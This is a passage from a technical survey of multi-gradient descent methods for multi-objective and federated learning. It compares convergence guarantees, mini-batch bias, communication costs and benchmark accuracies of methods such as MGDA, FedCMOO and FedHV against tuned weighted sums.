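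Clients may also disagree about which of several objectives matters most. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* lets each client state its own preference vector and groups the clients into clusters. Each cluster learns a starting model suited to a range of preferences, and a new client adapts it with a few examples of its own feedback. Both approaches avoid much of the conflict by letting clients use different models, so they cannot help when the purpose of the federation is to train a single model that applies the same rule to everyone.

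## What do the convergence theorems guarantee?

With smooth losses, theorems show that the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) brings the stationarity gap towards zero, and they bound how many steps this takes. But ordinary gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum of the losses has the same guarantee, so these theorems are no reason to prefer MGDA. The results below assume that all the data are in one place. Local training on separate clients adds errors and has its own theorems.

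### Converting the rates to one measure

Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, and Sampaio measure convergence by the stationarity gap G(x). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *STIMULUS*, and Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, use its square. If the squared gap falls as 1/T after T steps, the gap itself falls only as 1/√T. All rates below are for the unsquared gap.

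For non-convex losses, the theorems usually bound the smallest gap among the first T models, not the gap of the last one. Finding the model with the smallest gap would require computing full gradients at every step. But most of the proofs bound the average squared gap over the run, so a model picked at random from the run meets the same bound on average.

### The proof with exact gradients

Suppose that no client's gradient changes by more than L times the distance moved, and that MGDA uses a step size of 1/L. The proof takes four steps:

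1. Each update lowers every client's loss by at least G(x)²/(2L), by the result on finite steps given with MGDA's derivation.
2. It therefore lowers every weighted average of the losses by at least the same amount.
3. Fix any weights, and let Δ be the difference between the weighted average at the start and its lowest possible value. The total fall over T updates cannot exceed Δ.
4. T times the smallest squared gap is therefore at most 2LΔ, so the smallest gap is at most √(2LΔ/T).

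Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. If L and Δ are both 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes up to 20,000 steps.

The proof uses few of MGDA's properties. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves the same rate for any update that is a convex combination of the gradients and opposes none of them. The rate holds even if a run switches between MGDA and suitably rescaled versions of UPGrad and Nash-MTL from one step to the next.

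They also give a weaker sufficient condition, which is that the update d is a convex combination of the gradients and satisfies d·∇F(x) ≥ c‖d‖² for some fixed smooth function F and constant c > 0. The plain average of the gradients meets this condition, with the average loss as F and c = 1. Capped MGDA, a variant that limits each client's weight, also meets it, although its updates can raise some clients' losses. Avoiding such increases at every step is therefore sufficient for this rate but not necessary.

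### How much a small gap tells us

When the losses are convex, a small gap G(x) limits u(x), the largest improvement that another model could give every client at once. Sampaio shows that u(x) is at most R·G(x), where R is the largest distance from x to the minimiser of any weighted sum of the losses. If the losses are strongly convex, with curvature at least μ in every direction, u(x) is at most G(x)²/(2μ).

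The toy model with optima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) attains the second bound. At (0, ½) the gap is ½ and μ is 1, so no model can lower both losses by more than 0.125. Moving to (0, 0) lowers both by exactly that amount, from 0.625 to 0.5.

Hu, Ho and Yu also prove faster convergence for convex losses if no step raises any client's loss. A weighted average of the losses then approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/T. The run determines the weights, so a user cannot set them in advance.

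Without convexity, a very poor model can have a tiny gap. In the two-client example with exponential losses, the gap at w = −3 is about 0.0000009, because client 1's loss is nearly flat there. If training starts at w = −3, the model already meets a theorem's guarantee of a gap below 0.001 before the first step. Yet moving to w = 0 would cut both losses by more than a third, from about 1.00 and 0.98 to 0.63.

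### Why mini-batches bias the update

When training large models, gradients are usually estimated from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. If the weights are fixed and each gradient estimate is right on average, their weighted sum is too. But MGDA computes its weights from the same noisy gradients it then combines, so the errors in the weights and gradients are correlated, and the update can be biased, meaning wrong even on average.

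Suppose a model has one parameter and two clients. For each client, a random example has gradient −1 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2. The true gradient is then 1 for both clients, so lowering the parameter helps both. If MGDA draws one example per client, independently, there are three cases:

| Sampled gradients | Probability | MGDA's combination |
|---|---|---|
| both −1 | 0.64 | −1 |
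| one −1, one 9 | 0.32 | 0 |
| both 9 | 0.04 | 9 |

MGDA's combined gradient averages −0.28, so on average MGDA moves the parameter the wrong way and raises both losses. A plain average of the same gradients has the correct mean, 1. With 100 examples per client, MGDA's mean is about 0.77, the right sign but still too small. Liu, Dong and colleagues cite an example by Zhou and colleagues (2022) in which this kind of noise makes the method diverge.

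Huang and Chen show that, in general, an error of size δ in the gradients can change MGDA's update by an amount proportional to √δ, which is far larger than δ when δ is small. For example, if the two gradients are (0.99, 0.0995) and (1, 0), MGDA uses the first. If the 0.99 becomes 1, MGDA uses the second instead, so an error of 0.01 changes the update by about 0.1. In a scaled-down version of this example, an error of 0.0001 changes the update by about 0.01.

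This extreme sensitivity disappears when the gradients are clearly different. With two clients, it arises only when their gradients are nearly identical, which is also when the choice of weights matters least.

### Repairs for the bias

Liu and Vicente increase the batch size in proportion to the step number. Their original proof assumed that MGDA's weights change smoothly with the gradients, but Zhou and colleagues showed that this is false in general. Chen, Fernando and colleagues removed the assumption but could prove only that the gap falls as T^(−1/8).

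Huang and Chen prove a rate of T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, for their method MoRe. It also uses growing batches, but switches to fixed weights whenever the gradients are nearly degenerate, which for two clients means nearly identical. The proof uses the fact that errors in the gradients change the length of their shortest combination by at most the total error, even where the combination's direction changes abruptly. The argument treats the two kinds of step separately and works for any switching threshold, so it also covers Liu and Vicente's method, which never switches.

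Other fixes keep the batches small. CR-MOGM, by Zhou and colleagues, smooths the weights over successive steps, so they depend less on the current batch. MoCo, by Fernando and colleagues, keeps a running average of each gradient and computes both the weights and the update from these averages.

MoDo, by Chen, Fernando and colleagues, uses two independent batches. MGDA's weights depend on inner products of gradients, and if these are computed from a single batch, the same noise enters both factors and doesn't average out. In the one-parameter example, the squared gradient of a random example averages 17, while the square of the true gradient is 1. The product of gradients from two independent examples averages exactly 1. MoDo updates the weights in small steps using such products.

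STIMULUS, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, uses variance reduction. It stores an estimate of each gradient and updates it with the change in the gradient between successive models, measured on a small batch. Because successive models are close together, this change contains little noise. The basic version also recomputes the full gradients periodically.

The table gives the rates for smooth, non-convex losses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is the number of training examples, including repeats, that a method processes to reach a gap of ε on a dataset of n examples.

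| Method | Main further assumption | Gap after T steps | Examples for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA, exact gradients | none | T^(−1/2) | n/ε² |
| Growing batches | bounded noise | T^(−1/2) | 1/ε⁴ |
| CR-MOGM | bounded loss values | T^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁴ |
| MoCo | bounded loss values | T^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁴ |
| MoCo | bounded gradients | T^(−1/16) | 1/ε¹⁶ |
| MoDo | bounded gradients | T^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁴ |
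| STIMULUS | finite dataset | T^(−1/2) | n + √n/ε² |
| Fixed weighted sum, small batches | bounded gradients | T^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁴ |

Growing batches need fewer steps than MoDo but no fewer examples, because T steps use a number of examples proportional to T². Variance reduction can need far fewer examples. For a dataset of a million examples and a target gap of 0.01, the formulas in the last column give 10 billion examples for exact MGDA, 100 million for MoDo and 11 million for STIMULUS, which uses variance reduction. The formulas omit constants that could change these comparisons considerably.

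Huang and Chen also list MoCo+, a variance-reduced version of MoCo whose gap falls as T^(−1/3). They count SDMGrad (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) among the provably convergent methods but leave it out of their comparison of rates.

Another option is to draw one sample of N examples and treat it as the whole problem. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*, do this with a version of MGDA that adjusts its step size without computing losses. Its gradients are exact for the sample, so there is no mini-batch bias. The method reaches a gap of ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², but each step uses all N examples. They also prove that a model with a small gap on the sample has a small gap on the whole population if N is large enough.

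### Optimisation, generalisation and conflict avoidance

A small gap on the training data does not ensure a small gap on new data. Chen, Fernando and colleagues therefore write the gap on new data as the training gap plus a generalisation error. They also measure a conflict-avoidance distance, the squared difference between a method's average update and the update that exact MGDA would make.

In MoDo, a step size γ controls how quickly the weights respond to the gradients. Setting γ to 0 keeps the weights fixed, and a large γ makes the method behave like MGDA. With α as the step size for the model and n training examples, the bounds for non-convex losses are, up to constants:

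- training gap: 1/√(αT) + √α + √γ
- generalisation error: √(T/n)
- conflict-avoidance distance, averaged over the run: 1/(γT) + √(α/γ) + γ

More steps reduce the training gap but increase the generalisation error. Raising γ from a very small value brings the updates closer to MGDA's but increases the bound on the training gap.

The settings that give the smallest bound on the gap on new data make it n^(−1/6), the same as for fixed weights, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. But at those settings, the bound on the conflict-avoidance distance does not shrink as n grows. Settings that shrink both bounds give n^(−1/10) for the gap, and halving that takes 1,024 times as much data. With strongly convex losses, fixed weights give a bound of n^(−1/2) on the gap. MoDo matches this only if γ is so small that the theory no longer guarantees conflict avoidance.

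Chen, Fernando and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits. The objectives were three loss functions applied to the same images. More steps lowered the training gap and the conflict-avoidance distance but increased the generalisation error. A larger γ reduced the distance but increased the gap on both training and new data.

The conflict between a small training gap and a small conflict-avoidance distance may be partly specific to MoDo, since a different method or proof could improve these upper bounds. For two losses, Huang and Chen bound both quantities by N^(−1/4) after N examples. When MoDo's settings favour conflict avoidance, its bound on the distance is the same, but its bound on the training gap is the weaker N^(−1/8). The trade-off between training for more steps and generalising well remains.

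Even if the conflict-avoidance distance is zero, a single noisy update can raise a client's loss. The measure averages the updates before comparing them with MGDA's, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

### How fast any method can be

No choice of weights can improve the worst-case rates beyond a certain point. Sampaio proves this by turning hard problems with one loss into problems with several. Every client gets the same loss g, which is known to be hard to minimise, plus a multiple of the squared distance between some extra parameters and that client's own optimum for them. The clients have different optima for the extra parameters, so there is a real trade-off, but g still has to be minimised for all of them. The stationarity gap is at least the length of g's gradient, so the known lower bounds for g also apply to the gap.

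| Losses | For some problem, the gap after T steps is at least | Steps needed for a gap of ε, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | μR·((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^T | √κ · log(1/ε) |
| Convex | √(LΔ)/(4(T + 1)) | √(LΔ)/ε |
| Non-convex | c·√(LΔ/(T + 1)) | LΔ/ε² |

Here R is the distance from the starting model to the nearest Pareto-optimal one, κ is L/μ, Δ is the most that client 1's loss could fall from its starting value, and c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The bound for strongly convex losses applies to methods that build each new model from the starting model and the gradients computed so far. The other two bounds apply to every deterministic method that uses only losses and gradients.

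MGDA's bound of √(2LΔ/T) has the same order as the non-convex lower bound. For convex and strongly convex losses, Sampaio matches the lower bounds by minimising a fixed weighted sum of the clients' losses with accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum to each step. In the convex case, the gap after T steps is at most 2LR′/(T + 1), where R′ is the distance from the start to the minimiser of that sum. So in the worst case, finding a Pareto-stationary model for many clients is about as hard as finding a stationary model for one loss.

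### A fixed weighted sum has the same guarantee

The gap is the length of the shortest convex combination of the gradients, so it cannot exceed the length of any other. For any fixed weights λᵢ,

G(x) ≤ ‖λ₁∇f₁(x) + … + λₘ∇fₘ(x)‖.

The right-hand side is the gradient norm of the corresponding weighted sum. Each step of gradient descent with step size 1/L lowers that sum by at least the squared norm divided by 2L. The argument used for MGDA then gives a gap of at most √(2LΔ/T), with the same L and Δ. The bounds differ only in that MGDA's holds for all weights at once, so the smallest Δ applies, which can improve the constant but not the rate.

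The same reasoning applies to the more elaborate methods. Any theorem about several losses should also hold when all of them are copies of one weighted sum. Every choice of weights then gives the same gradient, so the method reduces to single-loss training, and the theorem bounds the gradient norm of that sum. By the inequality above, it also bounds the gap for the original clients. For example, applying STIMULUS's variance reduction to a fixed weighted sum gives the same rate as STIMULUS. Chen, Fernando and colleagues note that static weighting achieves the same stationarity guarantee as the earlier mini-batch methods.

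The theorems are still useful because they show that training can converge even when the weights change along the way. This was not obvious after the example in which mini-batch MGDA moved the wrong way. But a faster convergence rate in one paper than in another is not evidence that the faster method finds better compromises.

### What MGDA adds

With exact gradients and small enough steps, MGDA lowers every client's loss at every step until the model is stationary. Gradient descent on a weighted sum guarantees only that the weighted average of the losses falls. In the two-client example with exponential losses, gradient descent with equal weights, started at w = 0.01, raises client 2's loss from 0.64 to 0.98. The convergence theorems use the stationarity gap, which is zero throughout this run because every model between −1 and 1 is stationary, so their measure does not reflect the increase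 in client 2's loss.

The two methods can also stop at different models. If gradient descent on a weighted sum converges, the gradients cancel under the weights chosen in advance, whereas with MGDA they cancel under some set of weights not fixed in advance. MGDA can stop at compromises such as w = 0 in the exponential example, where descent on a weighted sum would not settle. Liu, Dong and colleagues present this as an advantage of multi-gradient methods, but the convergence rates do not show that MGDA will reach such models.

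### Optimality, fairness and coverage

For non-convex losses, none of these theorems guarantees a Pareto-optimal model, and finding one is NP-hard in general. Li, Wang and Chen explain that establishing Pareto optimality requires comparing a model with all others, whereas gradients only describe how the losses change near that model.

A stricter local test would also use curvature. With a single loss, second derivatives can show that a point with zero gradient is a maximum rather than a minimum. With several clients, the test should check curvature only along directions in which no client's loss rises to first order. Testing the curvature of a weighted sum of client losses in every direction would reject good compromises. In the exponential example, w = 0 is Pareto optimal even though it is a local maximum of the equally weighted sum. It passes the correct test because moving in either direction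 from w = 0 raises some client's loss to first order.

Using curvature during training does not by itself provide this stronger guarantee. *Second-order Methods for Multiobjective Composite Optimization* (2026) studies methods that use curvature to choose their steps, but their target is still first-order stationarity.

The theorems do not guarantee a fair compromise, because the gap is zero at every Pareto-optimal model, no matter how unequal its losses are. They also do not ensure that a loss with strict priority reaches its minimum. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) points out that MGDA can stop where conflicting gradients cancel, even though no single loss is stationary there.

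The theorems do not guarantee coverage of the front. Each run produces one model, and the rates do not depend on where on the front it lies. Liu, Dong and colleagues warn that variance reduction could bias the search towards particular regions of the front, and a bound on the gap cannot rule this out. Repeated runs from different starting points may produce different compromises, but the theorems do not bound how many runs are needed to come close to every part of the front.

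## How fast do federated versions converge, and at what communication cost?

Federated methods have proven convergence rates that match those of their centralised counterparts, but the proofs either allow only one local step or make the local steps so small that they hardly change the clients' models. The communication cost depends mainly on what information the server needs to set the weights. Some methods require each client to send a separate update for every objective, while others need only one or two vectors and a few numbers.

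All rates in this section are for the squared stationarity gap after T communication rounds, as in the papers on federated methods. If the squared gap falls as T^(−1/2), the gap itself falls as T^(−1/4), which is MoDo's rate in the centralised setting.

### What federation adds to the proofs

A centralised proof assumes that the server can get every objective's gradient at the current model, perhaps with some noise. Federation interferes with this in four ways:

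- **Local steps.** Client drift makes each client's update inaccurate. If gradients have length at most G and change by at most L times the distance moved, K steps of size η_L cause an error of up to about LGKη_L. Proofs control this error by shrinking Kη_L.
- **Client sampling.** When the objectives are tasks, a sample of clients gives a noisy estimate of each task's average gradient. When the objectives are clients, a sample leaves most of the objectives out of the round.
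- **Differing data.** The more the clients' gradients differ, the larger the errors from sampling and client drift. Proofs assume a bound on the differences or on the length of every gradient.
- **Separate updates.** The weights in the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) depend on inner products between the objectives' gradients. A server that receives only one combined update from each client cannot compute them.

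### Sampled clients as objectives

Hu and colleagues prove two theorems about FedMGDA+, both assuming that each client takes one local step on all its data. The first also assumes smooth losses and gradients of length at most M. Let σ_t be the typical distance between the update MGDA would make with every client and the one it makes with the sampled clients. If the step sizes η_t sum to infinity and the products σ_tη_t have a finite sum, the smallest expected squared gap so far tends to zero. The theorem gives no rate because the speed of convergence depends on how quickly σ_t shrinks.

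Those two conditions can hold together only if σ_t comes arbitrarily close to zero. When every client takes part, σ_t is zero and a constant step size gives the usual 1/T rate. When the server samples clients, σ_t need not shrink. In the toy problem with optima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a server that picks one client at random each round has a σ_t of at least 1 at every model, so the theorem never applies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since training without normalisation would still converge on this problem with suitably shrinking steps. Following a random client's gradient is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the average loss.

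If σ_t stays at a constant σ, the bound in the proof levels off at about 2Mσ. The squared gap is always at most M², so the bound is informative only when σ is below M/2. The CIFAR-10 experiments sampled clients, so there is no reason to expect that σ_t vanished there.

The second theorem gives a rate for convex losses. Every round must include a client whose loss is strongly convex and whose weight stays above some fixed positive level. With step sizes 2/(c(t+2)), the expected squared distance from the model to the nearest Pareto-stationary one is at most

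4M²/(c²(t + 3)),

where c depends on that client's curvature and weight. If M and c are both 1, bringing the squared distance down to 0.01 takes about 400 rounds. The condition on the weight is not automatic, since MGDA can give a client no weight at all, but it is unnecessary if every client's loss is strongly convex.

One step of the proof assumes that the stationary model nearest the current one is at least as good for every client, but this fails in the earlier example with two quadratic losses. There, the stationary model nearest (0.5, 0) is about (0.4996, 0.0099), where client 1's loss is 0.1253 instead of 0.1250. The theorem may still be true, but this proof does not establish it for losses with different curvatures.

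Neither proof covers the case where clients take several local steps per round. Hu and colleagues expect FedMGDA+ to optimise a proxy problem in that case, such as the proximal average, and leave the drawbacks of local steps to future work.

### One update for every objective

Yang and colleagues allow several local steps and usually take tasks as the objectives, with each task's loss averaged over clients. Their method FMGDA works as follows:

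1. Every client starts from the shared model and trains a separate copy for each of its tasks, taking K steps on all its data.
2. It sends the server the accumulated gradients from each copy.
3. The server averages these over clients, which gives one vector per task.
4. It computes MGDA's weights from those vectors and moves the model along their weighted sum.

For smooth losses with gradients of length at most G, S objectives and a server step size η, the smallest squared gap in T rounds is at most

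16Δ/(Tη) + 16η_L²K²L²G²(1 + S²)/η,

where Δ is the most that one of the losses could fall. The first term shrinks as 1/T, as with exact centralised MGDA. The second comes from local training and does not shrink with more rounds, so η_L must fall as 1/√T to preserve the rate. (The step-size limit in the theorem suits clients that send the average of their K gradients. The algorithm as printed sends the sum, which requires a server step K times smaller.)

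The local steps have to be tiny. With L and G equal to 1, ten local steps, two objectives and η = 0.5, keeping the second term below 0.01 requires an η_L of at most 0.0008. A client then moves less than 0.01 in a round. For strongly convex losses, the guarantee is exponentially fast convergence, but η_L must shrink exponentially as T grows.

FSMGDA replaces the full gradients with mini-batch estimates, and Yang and colleagues prove a rate of T^(−1/2). They assume that, for two independent examples ξ and ξ′,

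E‖∇f(x, ξ) − ∇f(y, ξ′)‖² ≤ α‖x − y‖² + βσ².

They argue that this is easy to satisfy, because a large enough β exists whenever the data are bounded. But the rate also requires β to shrink as 1/√T. Setting x = y turns the left side into twice the variance of the gradient estimate, so the variance must shrink too, and batches must grow in proportion to √T. With a fixed batch size, the bound has a constant term that more rounds do not reduce. Askin, Sharma and colleagues call this assumption impractical in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025).

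In experiments, local steps helped far more than this theory suggests. Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise two digits in one image and counted the rounds needed to reach a loss of 0.01. For the left digit with non-i.i.d. clients, training took 96 rounds with one local step, 24 with five, 13 with ten and 6 with twenty. The total number of local steps stayed between 96 and 130, so clients did similar amounts of computation but communicated up to 16 times less often.

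### Estimating the inner products from compressed gradients

With ten tasks, each client must upload ten model-sized updates in every round. Askin and colleagues avoid this with FedCMOO, which uses the fact that MGDA's weights depend only on a small table of inner products between task gradients. Clients cannot just send their own tables, because the server needs the inner products of the averaged gradients. For example, if two clients' gradients for a task are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each has squared length 1, but their average is zero. The server therefore needs some version of the gradients themselves.

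Each round therefore has two exchanges:

1. The sampled clients compute a gradient for every task, compress the whole set to about the size of one model and upload it.
2. The server averages the compressed gradients, estimates the inner products and updates the task weights. It sends the weights to the same clients.
3. Each client takes several local steps on the weighted sum of its task losses and uploads one model update.
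4. The server averages the updates.

To compress its gradients, a client arranges them in a square table and keeps the leading terms of a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table as a sum of simple patterns. With 10 million parameters and 10 tasks, the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Each pattern takes about 20,000 numbers, so an upload the size of one model can hold about 500 patterns.

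Askin and colleagues prove a rate of T^(−1/2) with client sampling and without FSMGDA's assumption of shrinking noise. They assume smooth losses, bounded gradients, bounded noise and bounded differences between clients. The theorem covers a modified version of their algorithm, in which the compression is unbiased and two independently sampled groups of clients supply the two factors of each inner product. Using independent groups keeps the inner-product estimates unbiased, which is also why MoDo uses two batches.

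They also calculate that the number of gradient computations grows linearly with the number of tasks, whereas for FSMGDA it grows with the fourth power. This calculation treats the compression error as fixed. The simplest unbiased compressor sends a random tenth of the entries, multiplied by ten. Its expected squared error is nine times the squared length of the input, and that factor grows with the number of tasks if the upload size is fixed.

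Like the centralised theorems, this one gives no reason to adapt the weights. One error term in the bound is proportional to β, the step size that controls how fast the weights change. Askin and colleagues note that setting β to zero removes this term and turns the method into FedAvg with fixed weights.

### Fewer rounds with larger messages

The August 2026 paper *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization* improves the rate to T^(−2/3) with a method called FSMGDA-M-VR. Like FSMGDA, it trains a separate copy of the model for each task, but it reduces the noise in the gradients. For each task, a local step uses the direction

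∇F(x_local, ξ) + (1 − β)(g_old − ∇F(x_old, ξ)),

where x_old is the previous shared model and g_old is the server's direction for that task in the previous round. Both gradients use the same random example ξ, so most of the noise cancels. If the loss on an example is ½x² + ξx, its gradient is x + ξ, and only β times the new noise enters the direction. The price is two gradient computations per example.

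The proof requires every client to take part in every round. It also assumes that the loss on each example is smooth, the noise is bounded, and gradients stay bounded during training. The combined length of the K local steps must shrink roughly as 1/T, which is even stricter than in FMGDA. Local steps still help because they supply more examples, and the main term in the bound depends on the product of local steps, clients and rounds. The experiments, however, used ten local steps with a constant local step size of 0.5.

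The number of rounds needed to reach a squared gap of ε grows as ε^(−3/2), compared with ε^(−2) for FSMGDA and FedCMOO. Ignoring constants, a target of ε = 0.01 takes 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000.

### Setting the weights from reported losses

*FedHV* (Dehghanpour, Azimi-Abarghouyi and Brinton, 2026) uses no inner products. The server fixes a reference loss rᵢ for each task, somewhat higher than the losses expected during training, and gives task i, whose current loss is fᵢ, a weight proportional to 1/(rᵢ − fᵢ). If both references are 2 and the losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

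These weights come from maximising the hypervolume, which for one model is the product of the distances rᵢ − fᵢ. Taking the gradient of the product's logarithm gives these task weights. PropFair weights clients by the same rule, but replaces the separate references rᵢ with one constant.

In each round, clients receive the model and the task weights, measure their task losses, and take local steps on the weighted sum. Each client returns one model update and its loss on each task. The server uses the losses to set the next round's weights, so each round needs only one exchange. Dehghanpour and colleagues choose the references by training for 20 rounds with equal weights and adding a margin.

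The average squared gradient of the log-hypervolume is at most a term that falls as T^(−1/2) plus a multiple of the squared error in the reported losses. Dividing this bound by a constant bounds the squared stationarity gap. When M of N clients take part, the sampling error in the reports is proportional to (N − M)/(M(N − 1)). This factor is about 0.09 with 10 of 100 clients and is zero only with full participation. Running more rounds or having each sampled client measure its losses on all its data does not reduce the sampling error.

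The floor probably affects which compromise the method reaches more than it affects stationarity. If the second task's loss in the example is reported as 1.7 instead of 1.5, its weight rises from 0.75 to 0.83. With small steps, training should still settle where the average update is close to zero. Because the noisy weights are non-negative and sum to 1, such a model is nearly Pareto stationary, even if another model scores better on the hypervolume objective.

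The proof also requires every true loss to stay below its reference throughout training. Dehghanpour and colleagues found that the reported losses did so in all their standard runs, but this does not guarantee that the true losses did.

### Guarantees and traffic compared

The table covers non-convex losses. A vector is a list of numbers as long as the model.

| Method | Objectives | Clients in each round | Assumption about client gradients | Squared gap after T rounds | Vectors each client uploads |
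|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMGDA+ | clients | a sample, if its error vanishes | bounded length | tends to 0, no rate | 1 |
| FMGDA | tasks or clients | all | bounded length | 1/T | 1 per objective it holds |
| FSMGDA | tasks or clients | all | bounded length, shrinking noise | T^(−1/2) | 1 per objective it holds |
| FedCMOO | tasks | a sample | bounded length and differences | T^(−1/2) | 2 |
| FSMGDA-M-VR | tasks | all | bounded length along the run | T^(−2/3) | 1 per task |
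| FedHV | tasks | a sample | bounded differences along the run | T^(−1/2) plus a floor | 1 |

A model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 MB if each number takes four bytes. With 10 tasks, each participating client then sends and receives the following amounts per round:

| Method | Upload | Download |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 40 MB | 40 MB |
| FedHV | 40 MB and 10 losses | 40 MB and 10 weights |
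| FedCMOO | 80 MB | 40 MB and 10 weights |
| FSMGDA | 400 MB | 40 MB |
| FSMGDA-M-VR | 400 MB | 440 MB |

The download for FSMGDA-M-VR is large because clients need the server's previous direction for every task as well as the new model. The paper's communication figure of one vector per task covers only the uploads.

A faster convergence rate can make up for larger messages if the target ε is small enough. Ignoring constants, a client that takes part in every round uploads 10ε^(−3/2) vectors in total with FSMGDA-M-VR and 2ε^(−2) with FedCMOO, so FSMGDA-M-VR uploads less once ε is below 0.04. At ε = 0.01, the client uploads 400 GB with FSMGDA-M-VR and 800 GB with FedCMOO. But FedCMOO can sample one client in ten, which cuts its average to 80 GB per client. The omitted constants could change any of these comparisons.

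FedCMOO saves no uploads with only two tasks, because FSMGDA then also sends two vectors. The saving is greatest with many tasks, such as the 40 face attributes in one of Askin and colleagues' experiments. If each client is a separate objective, a client's upload doesn't grow with the number of objectives, because each client has one loss and uploads one vector.

### Accuracy on a shared benchmark

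All three papers that followed FSMGDA used images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten MNIST digit. The tasks are to classify the photograph and the digit, and the table gives the test accuracy (%) on each, in that order. The FedHV results are for the less uneven of two data splits.

| Method | FedCMOO's experiments | FSMGDA-M-VR's experiments | FedHV's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
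| Equal fixed weights | – | – | 56.2 / 94.4 |
| FSMGDA | 58.2 / 96.2 | 54.2 / 93.3 | 51.9 / 94.4 |
| FedCMOO | 57.4 / 96.8 | 55.2 / 93.7 | 54.2 / 95.5 |
| FSMGDA-M-VR | – | 57.2 / 96.0 | – |
| FedHV | – | – | 57.6 / 93.4 |

FSMGDA's accuracy on the photographs varies by more than 6 points between papers. No new method in the table beats the best alternative in its own paper by more than 2 points on that task. FedCMOO-Pref, a variant of FedCMOO designed to keep the task losses in a chosen ratio, did better on the photographs, with 63.6%, but reached only 89.1% on the digits. Differences in set-up and tuning therefore matter at least as much as the choice of method. The faster rate of FSMGDA-M-VR does not give it a clear lead either. On images that combine a digit with an item of clothing, it reached 96.4% and 76.0%, compared with 94.9% and 77.5% for FedCMOO.

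On the two-digit images, FedCMOO scored 94.4% and 92.6%, compared with 92.3% and 88.2% for FSMGDA. Askin and colleagues attribute FSMGDA's lower scores to its separate copies of the model, which drift apart as each trains on its own task. The gap between the methods widened with more local steps.

Another experiment used two tasks with different kinds of loss. On the two-digit images, equal weights gave 10.5% accuracy on the first digit, close to guessing, and 93.4% on the second. FSMGDA did the reverse, with 94.6% and 17.7%, and FedCMOO was the most balanced, with 95.0% and 70.3%. The paper's text says equal weights favoured the first task, but its results show they favoured the second. The experiment shows that equal weights can fail when losses have different scales, but not how other fixed weights would have done.

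Dehghanpour and colleagues compared the methods in six settings. FedHV had higher average accuracy than both FSMGDA and FedCMOO in five of them, but so did equal weights in four. On one split of the face dataset, with its 40 attributes grouped into five tasks, equal weights and FedHV both averaged 87.9%, compared with 85.9% for FSMGDA and 84.7% for FedCMOO. FedHV's clearest gain was on the harder task in the table above. On that benchmark it also took 25% less training time than FedCMOO and 33% less than FSMGDA.

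### What the guarantees mean for a single client

In FedMGDA+'s theorems, each client is an objective. The theorems for FMGDA and FSMGDA also apply to this case if each client has its own row in Yang and colleagues' grid of tasks and clients, but the bound is then much weaker because S is the number of clients. With 100 clients, the earlier calculation for FMGDA limits the local step size to about 0.00002 instead of 0.0008. The theorems for FedCMOO, FSMGDA-M-VR and FedHV cover only task averages.

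A task's average loss can fall while one client's loss rises sharply. Suppose ten clients share two tasks and a model with one parameter w. On both tasks, nine clients have the loss ½(w − 1)² and the tenth has ½(w + 1)². Both task averages are lowest at w = 0.8. If training moves w from −0.5 to 0.8, each average falls from 1.025 to 0.18, while the tenth client's loss rises from 0.125 to 1.62. This run counts as a success under every theorem about task averages, because the gap is zero at w = 0.8.

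The model at w = 0.8 is also Pareto stationary when each client is treated as an objective, because the ten clients' gradients cancel there under equal weights. MGDA's rule that no step may raise a participant's loss is what protects the tenth client. Under that rule, training would stay at w = −0.5, where the other nine clients each have a loss of 1.125. The convergence theorems do not determine which of these outcomes occurs.

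In Yang and colleagues' grid, each client-task pair can also be its own objective. Six hospitals predicting two outcomes would give twelve objectives, and each hospital would still upload only two vectors. With exact gradients, a sufficiently small step would then not increase any hospital's loss on either outcome, but directions that reduce all twelve losses would be harder to find.

*FedCARE* instead trains a shared model on task averages, and then each hospital fine-tunes its own copy with its own objectives and the patient data that only it records. Compared with FedAvg, this improved AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, by up to 12.5% and cut the average size of numerical errors by up to 32%. Fine-tuning can help a hospital that the task averages neglect, provided the federation does not need a single model for all hospitals.

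## Do these methods beat a well-tuned weighted average in practice?

Specialised multi-task optimisers usually perform about as well as a weighted sum tuned with equal care, and the weighted sum takes less compute. But nearly all of this evidence concerns models with several tasks, not several clients. Only the benchmark using the small linear network trained on robot-arm data shows that the front has a non-convex part. The others test whether specialised methods improve ordinary training, but they don't test whether those methods reach compromises that weighted sums cannot.

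### Equal weights with ordinary regularisation

Before 2022, papers that proposed a specialised method typically reported that it beat a plain sum of the losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, suspected that the plain sum had lost through chance variation or too little regularisation. They compared it with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods:

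- IMTL gives the update the same angle to every task's gradient.
- GradDrop randomly drops gradient components whose signs differ between tasks.
- RLW draws new random weights at every step.

The benchmarks were images of two digits, 40 face attributes (CelebA), street scenes (Cityscapes), and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. For the image benchmarks, Kurin and colleagues trained the plain sum with the usual single-task techniques, such as dropout, early stopping and, where it helped, a penalty on large parameters. They chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data.

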